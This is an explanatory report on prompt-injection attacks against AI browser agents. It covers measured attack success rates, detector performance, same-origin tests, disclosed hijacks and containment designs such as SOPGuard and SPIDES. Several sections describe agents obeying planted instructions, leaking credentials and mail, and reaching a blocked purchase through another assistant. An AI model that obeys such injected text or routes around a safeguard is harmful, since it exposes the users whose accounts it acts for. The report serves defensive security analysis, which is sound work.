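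### Injections collected from real browsing

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tested both fixed and adapted attacks on the same commercial models. The team comes from Purdue, Rutgers and Perplexity, which makes the agentic browser Comet. The team started with pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. Software picked out about 1.1 million distinct candidates, and a panel of three AI models judged that 58,036 of them contained a real injection.

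Those pages are rare evidence of how often agents encounter injections in ordinary use. One vendor's agent encountered tens of thousands of poisoned pages in about a year. We can't calculate a rate from them, because the total number of pages read is missing and the software chose the candidates for looking suspicious. The count also leaves out injections that both the classifier and the screening text patterns missed.

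The injections mostly failed when replayed unchanged against seven models, succeeding on between 0.49% and 4.00% of 1,024 tasks. An automated attacker then revised the failed injections based on the agent's responses, with up to 64 attempts per task. The last column below covers only attacks that had to change something in the agent's workspace, such as a file or a sent message. The other attacks only had to change the agent's answer.

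| Model | Original injection | After adaptation | After adaptation, changes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |

Sonnet 5 was the most resistant of the seven models, as it was of the four in Anthropic's September test. In that test, with safeguards off, attackers with ten replayed attempts succeeded in 2 of 110 environments, or 1.8%. The 7.90% here is over four times as high. The two tests used different tasks and agent software, but the extra attempts and the feedback probably account for much of the difference. Both figures were measured without a probe or an action classifier.

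### Detection and false alarms

BrowseSafe++ pairs every attacked page with a clean copy, so it can measure missed attacks and false alarms on the same material. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested commercial models as detectors and also trained a small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard. The results below are for pages supplied as HTML, the code that defines a web page. The miss rates are calculated from the published accuracy and false alarm rates.

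| Detector | Attacks missed | Clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 2% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 21.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 20% | 4.0% |

The three commercial models show a tradeoff between missing attacks and flagging clean pages. GPT-5.5 caught nearly every attack but flagged a fifth of clean pages, while Opus 5.5 rarely flagged clean pages but missed about a fifth of attacks. BrowseSafe-Guard did better on both measures, partly because it had been trained on pairs from the same collection. Its performance also depended on the page's format. When it received the same pages as Markdown, a simplified text format, it missed about 6% of attacks and flagged 7.4% of clean pages.

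The injections cover dozens of languages, but about nine in ten include English. In 24.4% of pairs, the injection shares no language with the page around it, most often because the injection is in English and the page isn't. Chen, Zhang and colleagues publish no detection scores by language, so their results don't show whether a detector that works in English would also catch a Japanese or Russian injection.

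The detector BrowseSafe-Guard blocked most fixed attacks but gave limited protection against an attacker who adapted. Chen, Zhang and colleagues placed it in front of an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and it blocked 94.53% of the pages with original injections. After 64 attempts, the attacker still succeeded on 84.18% of tasks, compared with 93.55% without the detector. The detector missed nearly all the successful injections. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 97.85% to 91.21%.

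The detector did slow the attacker down. At eight attempts, the attacker's success rate was 60.35% with the detector and 78.91% without it. That helps only if the vendor notices the repeated attempts. Victims might not notice an attack, because in 182 of the 194 successful attacks that changed something in the guarded agent's workspace, the agent also finished the user's task.

One result still supports a separate detection step. When a model followed an injection during a task, it flagged the same page 74% of the time if asked separately whether the page contained an attack. Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.74% of pages, and Opus 5.5 on 15.83%. These figures include partial compliance, so they overstate the harm, but they show that a model can follow an attack during a task even though it can detect that attack when asked.

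### The missing test of a complete product

No independent study appears to have measured how often an adaptive attacker beats a current commercial browser agent with all its safeguards on. The Trajectory Labs test, which Anthropic commissioned, covered Claude Code, not the browser extension. Anthropic also takes part in public challenges, but its published browser figures come from its own evaluations. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, found no documented third-party testing of Comet.

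Such a test would take up to 7,040 browser sessions for a single product if an attacker had 64 attempts at each of 110 scenarios, and the vendor might replace the model before the results came out. Vendors could help by giving outside testers accounts, details of the safeguards and permission to publish whatever they find.

Outsiders have shown that the finished products can fail. The security firm LayerX got six AI browsers to reveal users' passwords, according to The Next Web's *"BioShocking" tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords*. Notebookcheck reports that Zenity Labs took over five leading browser agents at the Black Hat security conference in 2026. We can't calculate an attack success rate from these demonstrations without a count of the failed attempts.

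## Flaws found in released browser agents

In August 2025, researchers at Brave, which also makes a browser, found that instructions planted on a web page could take control of the agent in Perplexity's Comet. Two months later, Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025) described a second way to do this, using text in a screenshot that a person would not notice. OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations when it released Atlas that October, according to *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, a summary by one of the people who found the flaws. Outsiders have since found flaws in all the leading browser agents. Some are programming mistakes that a vendor can correct, but others arise because the agent's purpose requires it to carry information between websites that browsers normally keep separate.

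### The same-origin policy

An origin is roughly one website, identified by the protocol, host name and port in a page's address. The same-origin policy stops a page from reading or changing content that belongs to another origin. If a user has a bank's site open in one tab and an attacker's site in another, the attacker's code can't read the account balance or the cookies that keep the user logged in.

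The policy also applies within a single page. Many pages contain frames, which are smaller pages embedded from other sites, such as advertisements. The page and the advertisement can't read each other unless they explicitly allow it. Browsers enforce the policy in ordinary code, so an attacker can't get an exception by wording a page persuasively.

An agent can get around the same-origin policy without breaking it. Suppose a user asks the agent to summarize a private page that contains a hostile advertisement. The agent reads both, and if it follows an instruction in the advertisement to copy the private text into a form, the attacker receives the text. The advertisement's code never touched the page, because the agent moved the text using the same access as the user.

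### The University of Washington tests

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026), Roesner and Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington tested how seven products handle this boundary. They ran the tests in late January and early February 2026 on harmless pages they had built. Each page or frame named different animals that "Alice" liked, so an agent's answer to "what animals does Alice like?" showed which pages or frames it had read. If an agent failed a test, they repeated it at least three times in fresh chats and counted a single success as a yes.

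| Product | Reads frames from other sites | Reads masked passwords | Types into a page when the user asks | Obeys instructions on a page in a simple test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | No | With permission | With permission |
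| Edge with Copilot, Brave Leo AI, Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

Roesner and Kohlbrenner built a complete attack on Atlas in agent mode. In one version, a hostile page stole text from a frame belonging to another site, and in the other, a hostile frame stole text from the page around it. The second version is more worrying because many ordinary pages embed third-party advertisements, while sites with sensitive content usually refuse to load inside another site's page or load there without the user's login.

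This demonstration used a simplified injection. In the simple test in the table's last column, the user asked the agent to take whatever actions the page specified, so an agent that obeyed was arguably following the user's instructions. Claude, Gemini and Comet still refused. Roesner and Kohlbrenner did not find a working injection for those three, but they did not try hard to, because they were studying what an injection could do once it succeeded. All three agents could read content across sites and act on it, and the theft requires no other capabilities.

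Claude for Chrome was the only product that could run its own JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, inside any page or frame. In another demonstration, it used this ability to alter a page, following instructions in a frame from a different site. It made the change only after the user confirmed, even though Roesner and Kohlbrenner had chosen the setting that lets Claude act without asking.

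Atlas, Gemini and Comet also had a flaw that attackers could exploit without injecting instructions. The agents sometimes answered questions by combining saved information from different sites. A phishing page could therefore leave a false telephone number for a bank in an agent's memory, and the agent might give it to the user weeks later as the real one. A test that counts obeyed instructions would not detect this, because the page only has to state something false.

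### What the study establishes

Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that in products like these four, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. The argument doesn't depend on how often injections succeed. Before agents, a fixed rule kept a hostile page from accessing the user's bank, whatever words the page contained. An agent that reads and acts across sites relies partly on learned resistance instead, so the right words might get the page access, even if they are very hard to find.

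The study provides much less evidence about how likely an attack is. For three of the four products, it shows only that the preconditions exist. It also can't always distinguish what an agent is unable to do from what its model declines to do, so some of the "No" entries in the table might become "Yes" with a cleverer prompt. Google's mechanism for limiting the agent to relevant sites could narrow the gap in Chrome, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner could not tell how it determines relevance or whether hostile text can influence the result.

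Microsoft partly funded Roesner and Kohlbrenner's work through gifts, and they rank its Edge browser among the products with stronger security. I doubt the funding affected the ranking, which follows from simple tests that anyone can repeat. Edge's agent could read several tabs from different sites without asking, but it could not click or type. That advantage may already be gone. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* reports that by August 2026 the security firm Zenity was demonstrating an attack in which Edge's agent corrupted a database.

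All the vendors had more than 60 days' notice before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent responses that Roesner and Kohlbrenner call thoughtful. Anthropic, Perplexity and Firefox had not replied when the paper appeared. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a full end-to-end prompt injection.

OpenAI's reason makes sense for sorting bug reports, since a company can't pay for every attack that would work if some other defence failed. But it is a poor reason to consider the problem minor. OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection will remain a problem for its models, so it expects attackers to get past the models' defences from time to time.

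### Attacks with working injections

The security firm Trail of Bits describes its assessments of several agentic browsers in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*. In one attack, a planted instruction made the agent fetch private information from a site where the user was logged in and send it to the attacker. In another, the attacker sent the user a direct message on Instagram. When the user asked for a summary of recent messages, the agent leaked contact names and snippets of other conversations.

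The Instagram attack takes place within one site. Instagram, like any mailbox, shows the user's private messages and a stranger's text on the same site, so even a perfect same-origin policy would not separate them. Trail of Bits recommends restoring the boundary between sites. This would stop some thefts by preventing data from leaving the site, but the agent could still mix up the two kinds of text.

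Trail of Bits found that the models' training was "not a real obstacle in practice" to attacks. It doesn't name the products because the vendors declined to coordinate disclosure, so nobody else can check whether the attacks still work.

Zenity's attacks on Atlas and Claude in Chrome, published in August 2026, are the most complete demonstrations of injection through web pages and email against released agents. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* describes two attacks on Atlas that began with a comment planted under a post on X. In one, a user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in the post. Atlas instead went to WhatsApp and sent phishing messages to all the user's contacts.

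In the second attack, Atlas filled an Amazon cart and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. OpenAI had prevented the agent from clicking the final purchase button, and that restriction held, but the agent then asked Amazon's shopping assistant to place the order. A rule against one action gives little protection if the agent can reach the same result another way, and a vendor can't easily list every other way in advance.

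Zenity's attack on Claude began when a user asked the agent to summarize recent messages, including an email with hidden text. The agent's safeguards should have blocked a hostile script, but Zenity disguised the script as an ordinary software component. The script then copied the inbox and shared the user's Google Drive files with the attacker. Zenity also took over Slack and X accounts by having the agent pass on verification codes sent by email.

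According to Notebookcheck, this worked even in the mode where Claude asks before acting. One possible reason is that once a user of the classic side panel had approved a plan to read the mail, Claude might not have asked separately about the script.

These results don't contradict the zeros Anthropic reported, though they may seem to. Zenity reported the attacks in December 2025 and January 2026, before Anthropic published any results for auto mode. Zenity could also keep revising its attacks until one chain worked, whereas Anthropic's tests replayed old attacks.

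SecurityWeek reported that the flaws remained unpatched in August. However, a newer model or the action classifier might now stop the email that carried the injection, even without a software change that a researcher would recognise as a patch. Only rerunning the attack against the current product would show whether it still works.

### The game that six agents fell for

LayerX attacked the model's judgement directly by building a web page with a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers and asking six agents to solve it. Once the agents were acting as if the usual rules did not apply, the final step sent them to the user's private code repository to copy login credentials. All six gave the credentials to the attacker. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) noted that the credentials were in a harmless file LayerX had made for the test.

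The first safeguard, the model's training, failed. A second, user confirmation, was never used because none of the agents asked before copying from a logged-in account. LayerX thinks that asking the user at that point would have stopped the attack. That is probably right in this case, since a user who had asked the agent to win a game would not expect a request to open a work repository. An action classifier might have detected the same mismatch, although the page was designed to make the theft look like part of the game.

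The vendors' responses varied:

- **OpenAI** fixed the problem in Atlas.
- **Anthropic** tried to fix it in the Claude extension, but LayerX reports that the patch failed.
- **Perplexity** closed the report without acting on it.
- **Fellou, Genspark and Sigma**, which make smaller AI browsers, did not respond.

LayerX submitted its reports between October 2025 and January 2026 but did not publish until June 2026, by which time some of the products had changed.

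### Attacks that arrive through another extension

Two other disclosures involve no poisoned page at all. In both, the attacker first needs the user to install a malicious browser extension.

Manifold Security found a flaw in the Claude extension. Buttons on Anthropic's website can start any of nine preset tasks in the extension, three of which read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc or calendar. The extension did not check whether a person had clicked the button, so another extension with access to Anthropic's site could forge a click and start the task. The Hacker News (2026) reported this in July after examining the released code itself.

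The user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything in the default mode, but the task ran silently in the mode that acts without asking. The attacker could choose among the nine tasks but could not write new instructions. Anthropic had introduced that limit in May, after LayerX showed that any other extension could send Claude arbitrary instructions.

Manifold reported the forged click on 21 May. Anthropic closed the report, saying that an earlier one already covered the underlying problem, which "remains open pending a complete fix". Manifold suggested a one-line correction, but the flaw was still there on 14 July, eight releases after the version Manifold had tested. Anthropic announced the extension's general release the following month, so the flaw may have been fixed since.

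BragJack, which the firm Forever Security disclosed in September, reached deeper into the browser. It affected five products, each with a browser component that carries out commands only from one trusted web page. The firm's extension took control of that page and sent commands as if it were the vendor. It needed only two common permissions, one of which ad blockers also use.

The effects differed by product, according to The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026). On Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome, the extension could direct the agent. Chrome and Comet exposed the user's local files, and only Chrome gave access to the camera and microphone. Google fixed the Chrome flaw in January 2026, and Microsoft fixed the one in Edge on 2 July. All five vendors paid bounties, from $600 for the Claude finding to $7,000 each for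 Chrome and Comet, which means they accepted the reports but not necessarily that they fixed the flaws.

### Why injection tests don't cover these attacks

Page-injection tests put instructions in content the agent reads, whereas the extension attacks send them through the channel that carries the user's or vendor's commands. The forged instructions look like real ones, so the attacks don't rely on confusing the model about whom to obey.

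The other layers have the same problem. Claude's probe doesn't scan the request that started the task. Because the attacker supplied that request, reading the mailbox looks legitimate to the action classifier. Manifold's forged click worked whichever Claude model the user had selected, and even a model that resisted every prompt injection would be just as exposed to it.

User approval is the only safeguard in Claude in Chrome that clearly guards against the forged click. BragJack may have bypassed even user approval in some products, because it sent commands directly to the component that carries them out.

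One objection is that a user with a malicious extension is in trouble anyway. Such extensions are common enough, and the two groups described here did not need to hijack an agent. *19 browser extensions were caught stripping browser security to steal passwords* (Cubbins, 2026) reported on a group found in Chrome and Edge in August 2026. Earlier, LayerX had identified 30 fake AI assistants with a total of 260,000 installations, according to eWeek's *Fake AI Chrome Extensions Exposed 260,000 Users, Targeting Gmail*.

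The objection is partly right, so these flaws add less harm than the demonstrations suggest. But an ordinary extension can only change web pages. It can't read files on the computer or switch on the camera, and it may have permission for only a few sites. The agent has wider access, and a flaw like BragJack gives the extension that access. These attacks also show that a vendor's injection rate, however carefully measured, covers only part of the product's risk.

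### What vendors have fixed

| Flaw | Attacker's way in | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Any website could send prompts to the Claude extension | A web page | Fixed on 15 January 2026 |
| Theft across sites in Atlas | A page or frame, with a working injection | OpenAI declined the report, then closed Atlas in August 2026 |
| Game that rewards wrong answers | A web page | Fixed in Atlas; Anthropic's patch failed; no reported fix for the other four |
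| Hijacks of Atlas and Claude by post or email | Ordinary content | Unpatched when published in August 2026 |
| Forged clicks in the Claude extension | Another extension | Unpatched on 14 July 2026 |
| BragJack | Another extension | Fixed in Chrome and Edge |

The first row shows how well the process can work. The security firm Koi reported the flaw on 26 December 2025, Anthropic confirmed it the next day, and a fix reached users within three weeks. Koi then verified that its attack no longer worked. The flaw was a check that accepted instructions from too many web addresses, so Anthropic could write a stricter check and know that it was correct.

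Vendors have less reliably fixed flaws that come from the agent's ordinary behaviour. Anthropic classed Zenity's reports as "informative", and some vendors told Zenity that the behaviour was intended. Perplexity blocked Comet's access to the user's files, but Zenity got around the fix twice. Borah (2026), in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model*, distinguishes the bugs that vendors fix from the authority the agent has while it works, "which no patch touches". Customers pay for an agent that can read strangers' text while logged in as the user, so a vendor can't remove that ability as it would a faulty check.

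The forged click is an exception to this division because it is a plain software bug, yet it was still open after eight releases. It probably stayed open more because of Anthropic's priorities than because it was hard to fix. The company may have judged the remaining risk acceptable because the approval prompt is on by default.

OpenAI has discontinued Atlas, so it can no longer be retested. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) describes the closure as a product reshuffle, not a response to security findings. OpenAI told users to leave before the closing date because a discontinued browser might stop receiving security updates. Atlas's successors also read pages and act with the user's logins, but nobody appears to have published a repeat of the University of Washington tests on them. The successors may have kept the design that those tests examined. OpenAI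 or an outsider could check this fairly easily because Roesner and Kohlbrenner have released their test pages.

### How far to trust the finders

Most of the companies that disclosed these flaws have a commercial interest in them. LayerX advertises its browser security platform alongside its coverage of the game attack, such as Noa's *New BioShocking attack manipulates AI browser into data theft* (2026). OODA Loop's *Unpatched Claude for Chrome Flaw Lets Extensions Read Gmail, Calendar* identifies Manifold as an AI security firm. Zenity announced a $125 million funding round in the same week as its Black Hat demonstrations, and its summary of the event ends with an invitation to book a product demonstration. Brave makes a browser that competes with Comet.

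These interests affect what the firms choose to publish more than whether it is true. A company selling protection has no reason to report failed attacks or emphasize the conditions an attack requires. But a working demonstration is hard to fake when the vendor has the details, and several vendors confirmed reports by fixing the flaws or paying for the reports. The weakest claims are those supported only by one firm's account, including the BragJack results for Comet, Opera Neon and Claude, and LayerX's statement that Anthropic's patch failed.

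### Losses to real users

None of these disclosures reports a confirmed loss to a real user from a hijacked browser agent. The Hacker News describes the BragJack findings as demonstrations, "not attacks seen in the wild". The researchers attacked their own accounts or test files.

Lists of AI incidents can present demonstrations as actual harm. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor with AI-written summaries. OECD's *BioShocking Exploit Exposes Major Security Flaws in AI Browsers* (2026) calls the harm from LayerX's game "direct and realized", although the stolen credentials came from a test file. It also credits the attack jointly to LayerX and the University of Washington, apparently by merging two separate studies. OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026) similarly describes Zenity's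 conference demonstrations as causing significant harm to users.

Zenity found a live criminal campaign that hid instructions for stealing credentials in skills, which are add-on instruction files for AI agents. The attackers copied legitimate skills, let the copies build up a clean record, and only then added the malicious instructions. The affected family of skills had more than a million installations in total before the hosts removed it. The campaign targeted developers' machines rather than browser agents, but it shows that criminals already consider AI agents worth attacking.

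The lack of reported losses could mean that the safeguards work, that few criminals have tried, or that victims and vendors don't notice the losses. Limited evidence supports the first explanation. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues replayed injections collected from one deployed agent's browsing, at most 4% succeeded against any of the seven models. Models alone seem able to resist most injections currently on the web.

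The same collection is evidence that people are trying to attack browser agents. It contains about 58,000 pages with real injections, which the agent read in roughly a year. At the replay rates of 0.49% to 4%, about 280 to 2,300 of them would have worked. The true number could lie well outside that range, because the deployed agent may have had safeguards that the replay lacked, or a weaker model. Some successes would only have changed an answer. Still, the calculation suggests that at least one agent has very likely followed a hostile instruction while working for a real user.

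Low use also helps explain why criminals don't target browser agents more, though less than it did in 2025. VPNCentral's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks* reports that the Chrome Web Store listed the Claude extension at more than 3 million users. That is enough people to attract criminals, but not all of them let the agent use their email. For now, criminals who want bank logins have easier options, such as phishing and password-stealing extensions, which work on people who have never used an agent and require no research into a model's weaknesses.

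Poor detection seems to me at least as important. To the mail service or shop, a hijacked agent looks like the customer. IANS's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome Extension Allows Threat Actors to Hijack AI Agents* (2026) notes that attackers using the earlier extension flaw reported by LayerX could also erase the evidence. In the BrowseSafe++ tests, hijacked agents usually also finished the user's task. If an account were later found emptied, the victim and the bank would probably suspect a stolen password.

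The absence of reports of criminal attacks is moderate evidence against large campaigns that victims would notice, but very weak evidence against the quiet copying of mail and documents, which is what most of the demonstrations achieved. If criminals had been using hijacked agents to send WhatsApp messages to thousands of victims' contacts, or to order goods on victims' cards, many people would have complained, and someone would probably have traced the common cause.

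## Designs that limit what a hijacked agent can do

Willison and other critics would rather assume that some injections will succeed and limit the harm with fixed rules, an approach known as containment. Anthropic accepts part of this argument. In *How we contain Claude across products*, it distinguishes supervising what an agent does from limiting what it can do, and concedes that protection in the model "will never be 100% effective".

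In a February 2026 exercise inside Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a set of ordinary-looking instructions, one of which told it to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, a classifier had no mismatch to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's surroundings would have stopped the attack, such as blocking the outgoing connection or keeping the credentials out of reach. Such limits can also reduce interruptions. A sandbox for Claude Code cut permission prompts by 84% because the agent could work freely inside it.

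A browser agent is harder to contain because people use it to reach the open web and their own accounts. Two research designs from 2026 try to contain such agents with rules about where data may go.

### SOPGuard

SOPGuard, described in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), applies the same-origin policy to the agent itself. The researchers first measured how often agents carry private data between websites. They built imitation banks, mailboxes and shops holding fictional data, then planted instructions on imitation forums, social media pages and forms. In about two thirds of 150 runs on ChatGPT Atlas, the agent wrote the private data into the attacker's page.

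Leaks also happened without an attacker. When a page contained a frame from another site and the user asked for a summary of the page in a text box, the open-source browser BrowserOS copied the frame's private data every time.

The team then added SOPGuard to BrowserOS. It works in four steps:

1. When the agent reads a page, the software stores the text with a label naming the site it came from.
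2. When the agent produces new text, such as a summary, the model identifies which stored text it drew on, and the new text inherits those labels.
3. Before the agent types anything into a page, the software compares the text's labels with that page's site.
4. If any label differs, the software pauses and asks the user to approve or deny the action.

The second step relies on the model's judgement, so SOPGuard is only partly a fixed rule. Labelling all new text with every site visited would remove this reliance, but it would cause constant false alarms. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 scored at least 0.955 out of 1 for overlap between their inferred labels and the correct ones, while a smaller model did worse. Attacks that also tried to corrupt the labelling did only slightly better than the original attacks, although Wang and colleagues accept that stronger attacks may be possible.

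With SOPGuard running, the rate of unauthorised transfers in the main tests fell to zero. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before and took 2% to 6% longer. But a transfer that the user approves doesn't count as unauthorised, so the result shows that SOPGuard prompted the user whenever it needed to, not how often real users would make the right decision.

### How SPIDES tracks data

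*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that the boundary between websites is the wrong place for the rule. In one of the paper's attacks, a direct message on a social network told the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into the user's public profile. The address never left the site, so SOPGuard did not ask for approval, and the attack worked in all 25 runs. SOPGuard did ask for approval in all 25 runs of a harmless task, checking a speaker's discount on one site against its usual price on another, because the product's name had crossed between sites. It also misses unwanted actions, such as an order or a deletion, that carry no data from another site.

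SPIDES labels each part of a page with whether the site's operator vouches for it and who may read it. On a shop's product page, the price is trusted and public, a customer's review is untrusted and public, and the saved card number is trusted but readable only by the user and the shop. The user lists the sites whose operators they trust, and those operators write the labels into their pages. Content from any other site counts as untrusted.

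The agent then sees placeholders where the review and the card number would be. It can pass a placeholder to a second model, which reads the hidden text but has no tools. The second model's answer also stays hidden from the agent. Or the agent can reveal the text to itself. If it reveals something untrusted, SPIDES treats everything the agent does afterwards as influenced by that text. If it reveals something private, SPIDES shortens the list of sites that may receive the agent's data. SPIDES does not loosen these restrictions later in the task.

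Before each action, the software applies a fixed rule:

| Action | Condition for going ahead without asking |
|---|---|
| Reading a page | None |
| Clicking, navigating or submitting a form on a trusted site | No untrusted text has influenced the action |
| The same actions on any other site, or typing without submitting on any site | No untrusted text has influenced the action, or the destination may read the data |
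| Running code | Never allowed |

The destination test is a matter of overlapping sets. If R<sub>ctx</sub> is the set of readers allowed to see everything revealed to the agent so far, and R<sub>arg</sub> is the set allowed to see the hidden values it is about to send, then site o may receive the data only if:

o ∈ R<sub>ctx</sub> ∩ R<sub>arg</sub>

Suppose the agent has read a note that may be shared with the user's mail and calendar sites, and then tries to send a hidden value that may be shared only with the calendar. The rules allow it to send the value only to the calendar. The user can approve an action that breaks a rule, unless that action is running code.

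### What the tests found

Zverev and colleagues tested both designs on MicroNet, a set of 28 imitation websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. For 50 of the attacks, they assumed that the agent's main model was completely fooled, so once a hostile instruction reached that model, the software replaced its next actions with the attacker's. The results below are averages over five runs.

| Model | Tasks completed: no defence | SOPGuard | SPIDES | Attacks succeeded: no defence | SOPGuard | SPIDES |
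|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.1% | 93.2% | 86.1% | 95.7% | 57.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88.2% | 85.7% | 77.1% | 95.0% | 58.2% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.1% | 92.5% | 73.2% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.9% | 66.1% | 69.3% | 71.8% | 65.7% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.2% | 58.2% | 67.1% | 57.5% | 53.2% | 0% |

SOPGuard's high rates here are consistent with its earlier zero. Half of MicroNet's attacks try to cause an unwanted action instead of a leak, and 26 of the 56 stay within one site, so many fall outside what SOPGuard is designed to stop. The zero for SPIDES follows largely from its rules, and the test mainly confirms that the software applies them correctly when every label is right.

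Hiding untrusted text protects less without the tracking. An earlier design called UCM also hides this text, but lets the second model pass simple answers, such as a number, back to the agent. UCM stopped every planted instruction, but attacks that planted false data succeeded 43% to 63% of the time. The test set had only six attacks of this kind.

SPIDES lowered task completion by 5 to 11 percentage points on the GPT models and Sonnet 5. It raised completion on Opus 5.5 because masking hid login details and phishing messages, which had led safety filters to block some of the model's responses. Model usage cost roughly twice as much as with no defence.

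The larger drawback is probably the demand on the user's attention. SPIDES required 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. When Zverev and colleagues held every design to the same guarantees as SPIDES, SPIDES completed more tasks than SOPGuard with up to eight approvals allowed. But they assumed an ideal user who refuses every request an attacker has influenced. The testers in Anthropic's coding study approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. In ordinary use, SPIDES would therefore let through some of the attacks that lead to an approval request.

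### What SPIDES does not cover

The design depends on website operators adding labels and keeping them accurate. Zverev and colleagues compare the labels to the accessibility information that many sites already provide. However, SPIDES treats any unlabelled part of a trusted site as trusted and public. If a user listed a shop that had not labelled its reviews, SPIDES would trust a hostile review as much as the shop's own text. A user who listed popular sites before their operators had labelled them would get very little protection.

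SPIDES also treats each website as a single reader. It can't distinguish a colleague from a stranger on the same mail service, so it may allow private text to reach the wrong person without leaving the site. Its agent reads a text description of each page, whereas Claude in Chrome also uses screenshots, which would need a different masking method. SPIDES trusts the browser and the user's request, so if a malicious extension forged the request, as in the attacks on the Claude extension, SPIDES would treat it as trusted.

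### A separate browser for the agent

Vendors have adopted coarser limits that don't require every website to cooperate. In August 2026 Anthropic gave Cowork its own browser, which doesn't share the user's tabs, bookmarks or passwords, according to the company's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork*. If an attacker hijacks the agent before the user has signed in to any site in that browser, the agent can't open the user's mailbox or bank account. It could still return false research or type information from the user's task into a malicious form. It might also misuse files in any folder the user had shared with Cowork.

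The isolation weakens as the user adds logins. Users can import logins from their normal browser, and the Cowork browser keeps them for later sessions. At launch, the import left banking, email and single sign-on sites unselected by default, according to the August version of Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork*. A later version of the page describes a list in which every site starts selected, with those sites labelled and placed first. A user who accepts the defaults now gives the agent much of the access that using a separate browser had prevented.

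Companies can turn off login import, but it is on by default for Team and most Enterprise customers. Logins that users imported before it was turned off remain until they expire or the user clears them, according to Anthropic's guide for administrators.

Anthropic also doesn't recommend the separate browser for the riskiest work. It suggests that browser for jobs such as research and collecting invoices, and Claude in Chrome for "working through your inbox". Yet in its safety advice for the Chrome extension, Anthropic strongly discourages use on sites containing other people's personal information, which would rule out almost any inbox. It also recommends using a separate browser profile without access to sensitive accounts. A user who followed all this advice would be much safer, but would lose one of the main reasons to install the extension.

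### Claude Duet

Claude Duet, which Anthropic released to a limited group of American subscribers in October 2026, works on connected accounts while the user is away, using its own computer and browser in the cloud. According to *Claude Duet 的四道憑證防線，能搬回自家專案* (2026), in which the iThome contributor 17802032796 summarizes Anthropic's safety page, the browser accepts only a fixed set of commands, such as opening a page, clicking and typing, and returns only page text and downloaded files. The model never receives the user's passwords, cookies or sign-in tokens.

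Duet asks the user for approval before it makes a payment, deletes information or sends a potentially sensitive message. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue*, reports that the request shows the content and every recipient, and that it sits outside the model, so text on a web page can't answer it. Some actions are off limits even with approval, including trading securities and moving money between bank accounts.

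A hijacked Duet could still read the accounts it is connected to and take any action that doesn't trigger a request. Its protection for messages depends partly on a classifier that looks for sensitive information, which Anthropic admits may miss some, so Duet could send a harmless-looking message without the user seeing it. Attackers could also exploit Duet's memory. Anthropic warns that an injection saved in an agent's memory reloads every time the agent starts, so one malicious email might affect tasks weeks later.

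Careless approval may be a bigger problem for Duet than for an agent in a side panel, because the user may see the request hours later, on a phone, without having watched the steps that led to it.

### Hidden passwords and approved sites

Another feature lets the agent sign in without learning the password (Fadilpašić, *Claude can now enter all your passwords for you*, July 2026). The agent asks the password manager 1Password for a login, the user approves the request in 1Password's own app, and 1Password fills in the form while the agent's view of the page is paused. If the sign-in fails, 1Password clears the form before the agent can see the page again. It fills in a login only on a site that matches the saved one, so even a convincing fake of a bank's site would not receive the bank password.

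This protects the password well, even from an agent that can read masked fields, as University of Washington researchers found Claude for Chrome could. But it doesn't limit what the agent can do once it has signed in. 1Password lists this as an accepted risk and notes that the agent's behaviour then depends on the agent product's own safeguards. The feature also doesn't hide verification codes sent by email, which Zenity's attack on Claude used to take over accounts.

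An administrator's list of approved sites applies to both the Chrome extension and the Cowork browser. It should keep the agent off unfamiliar sites, but an attacker may be able to collect stolen data through an approved one. An outsider reported such a flaw in Cowork. A malicious file contained instructions for the agent to upload the user's documents to Anthropic's own service, using the attacker's account. The network filter let the files through because the address was approved.

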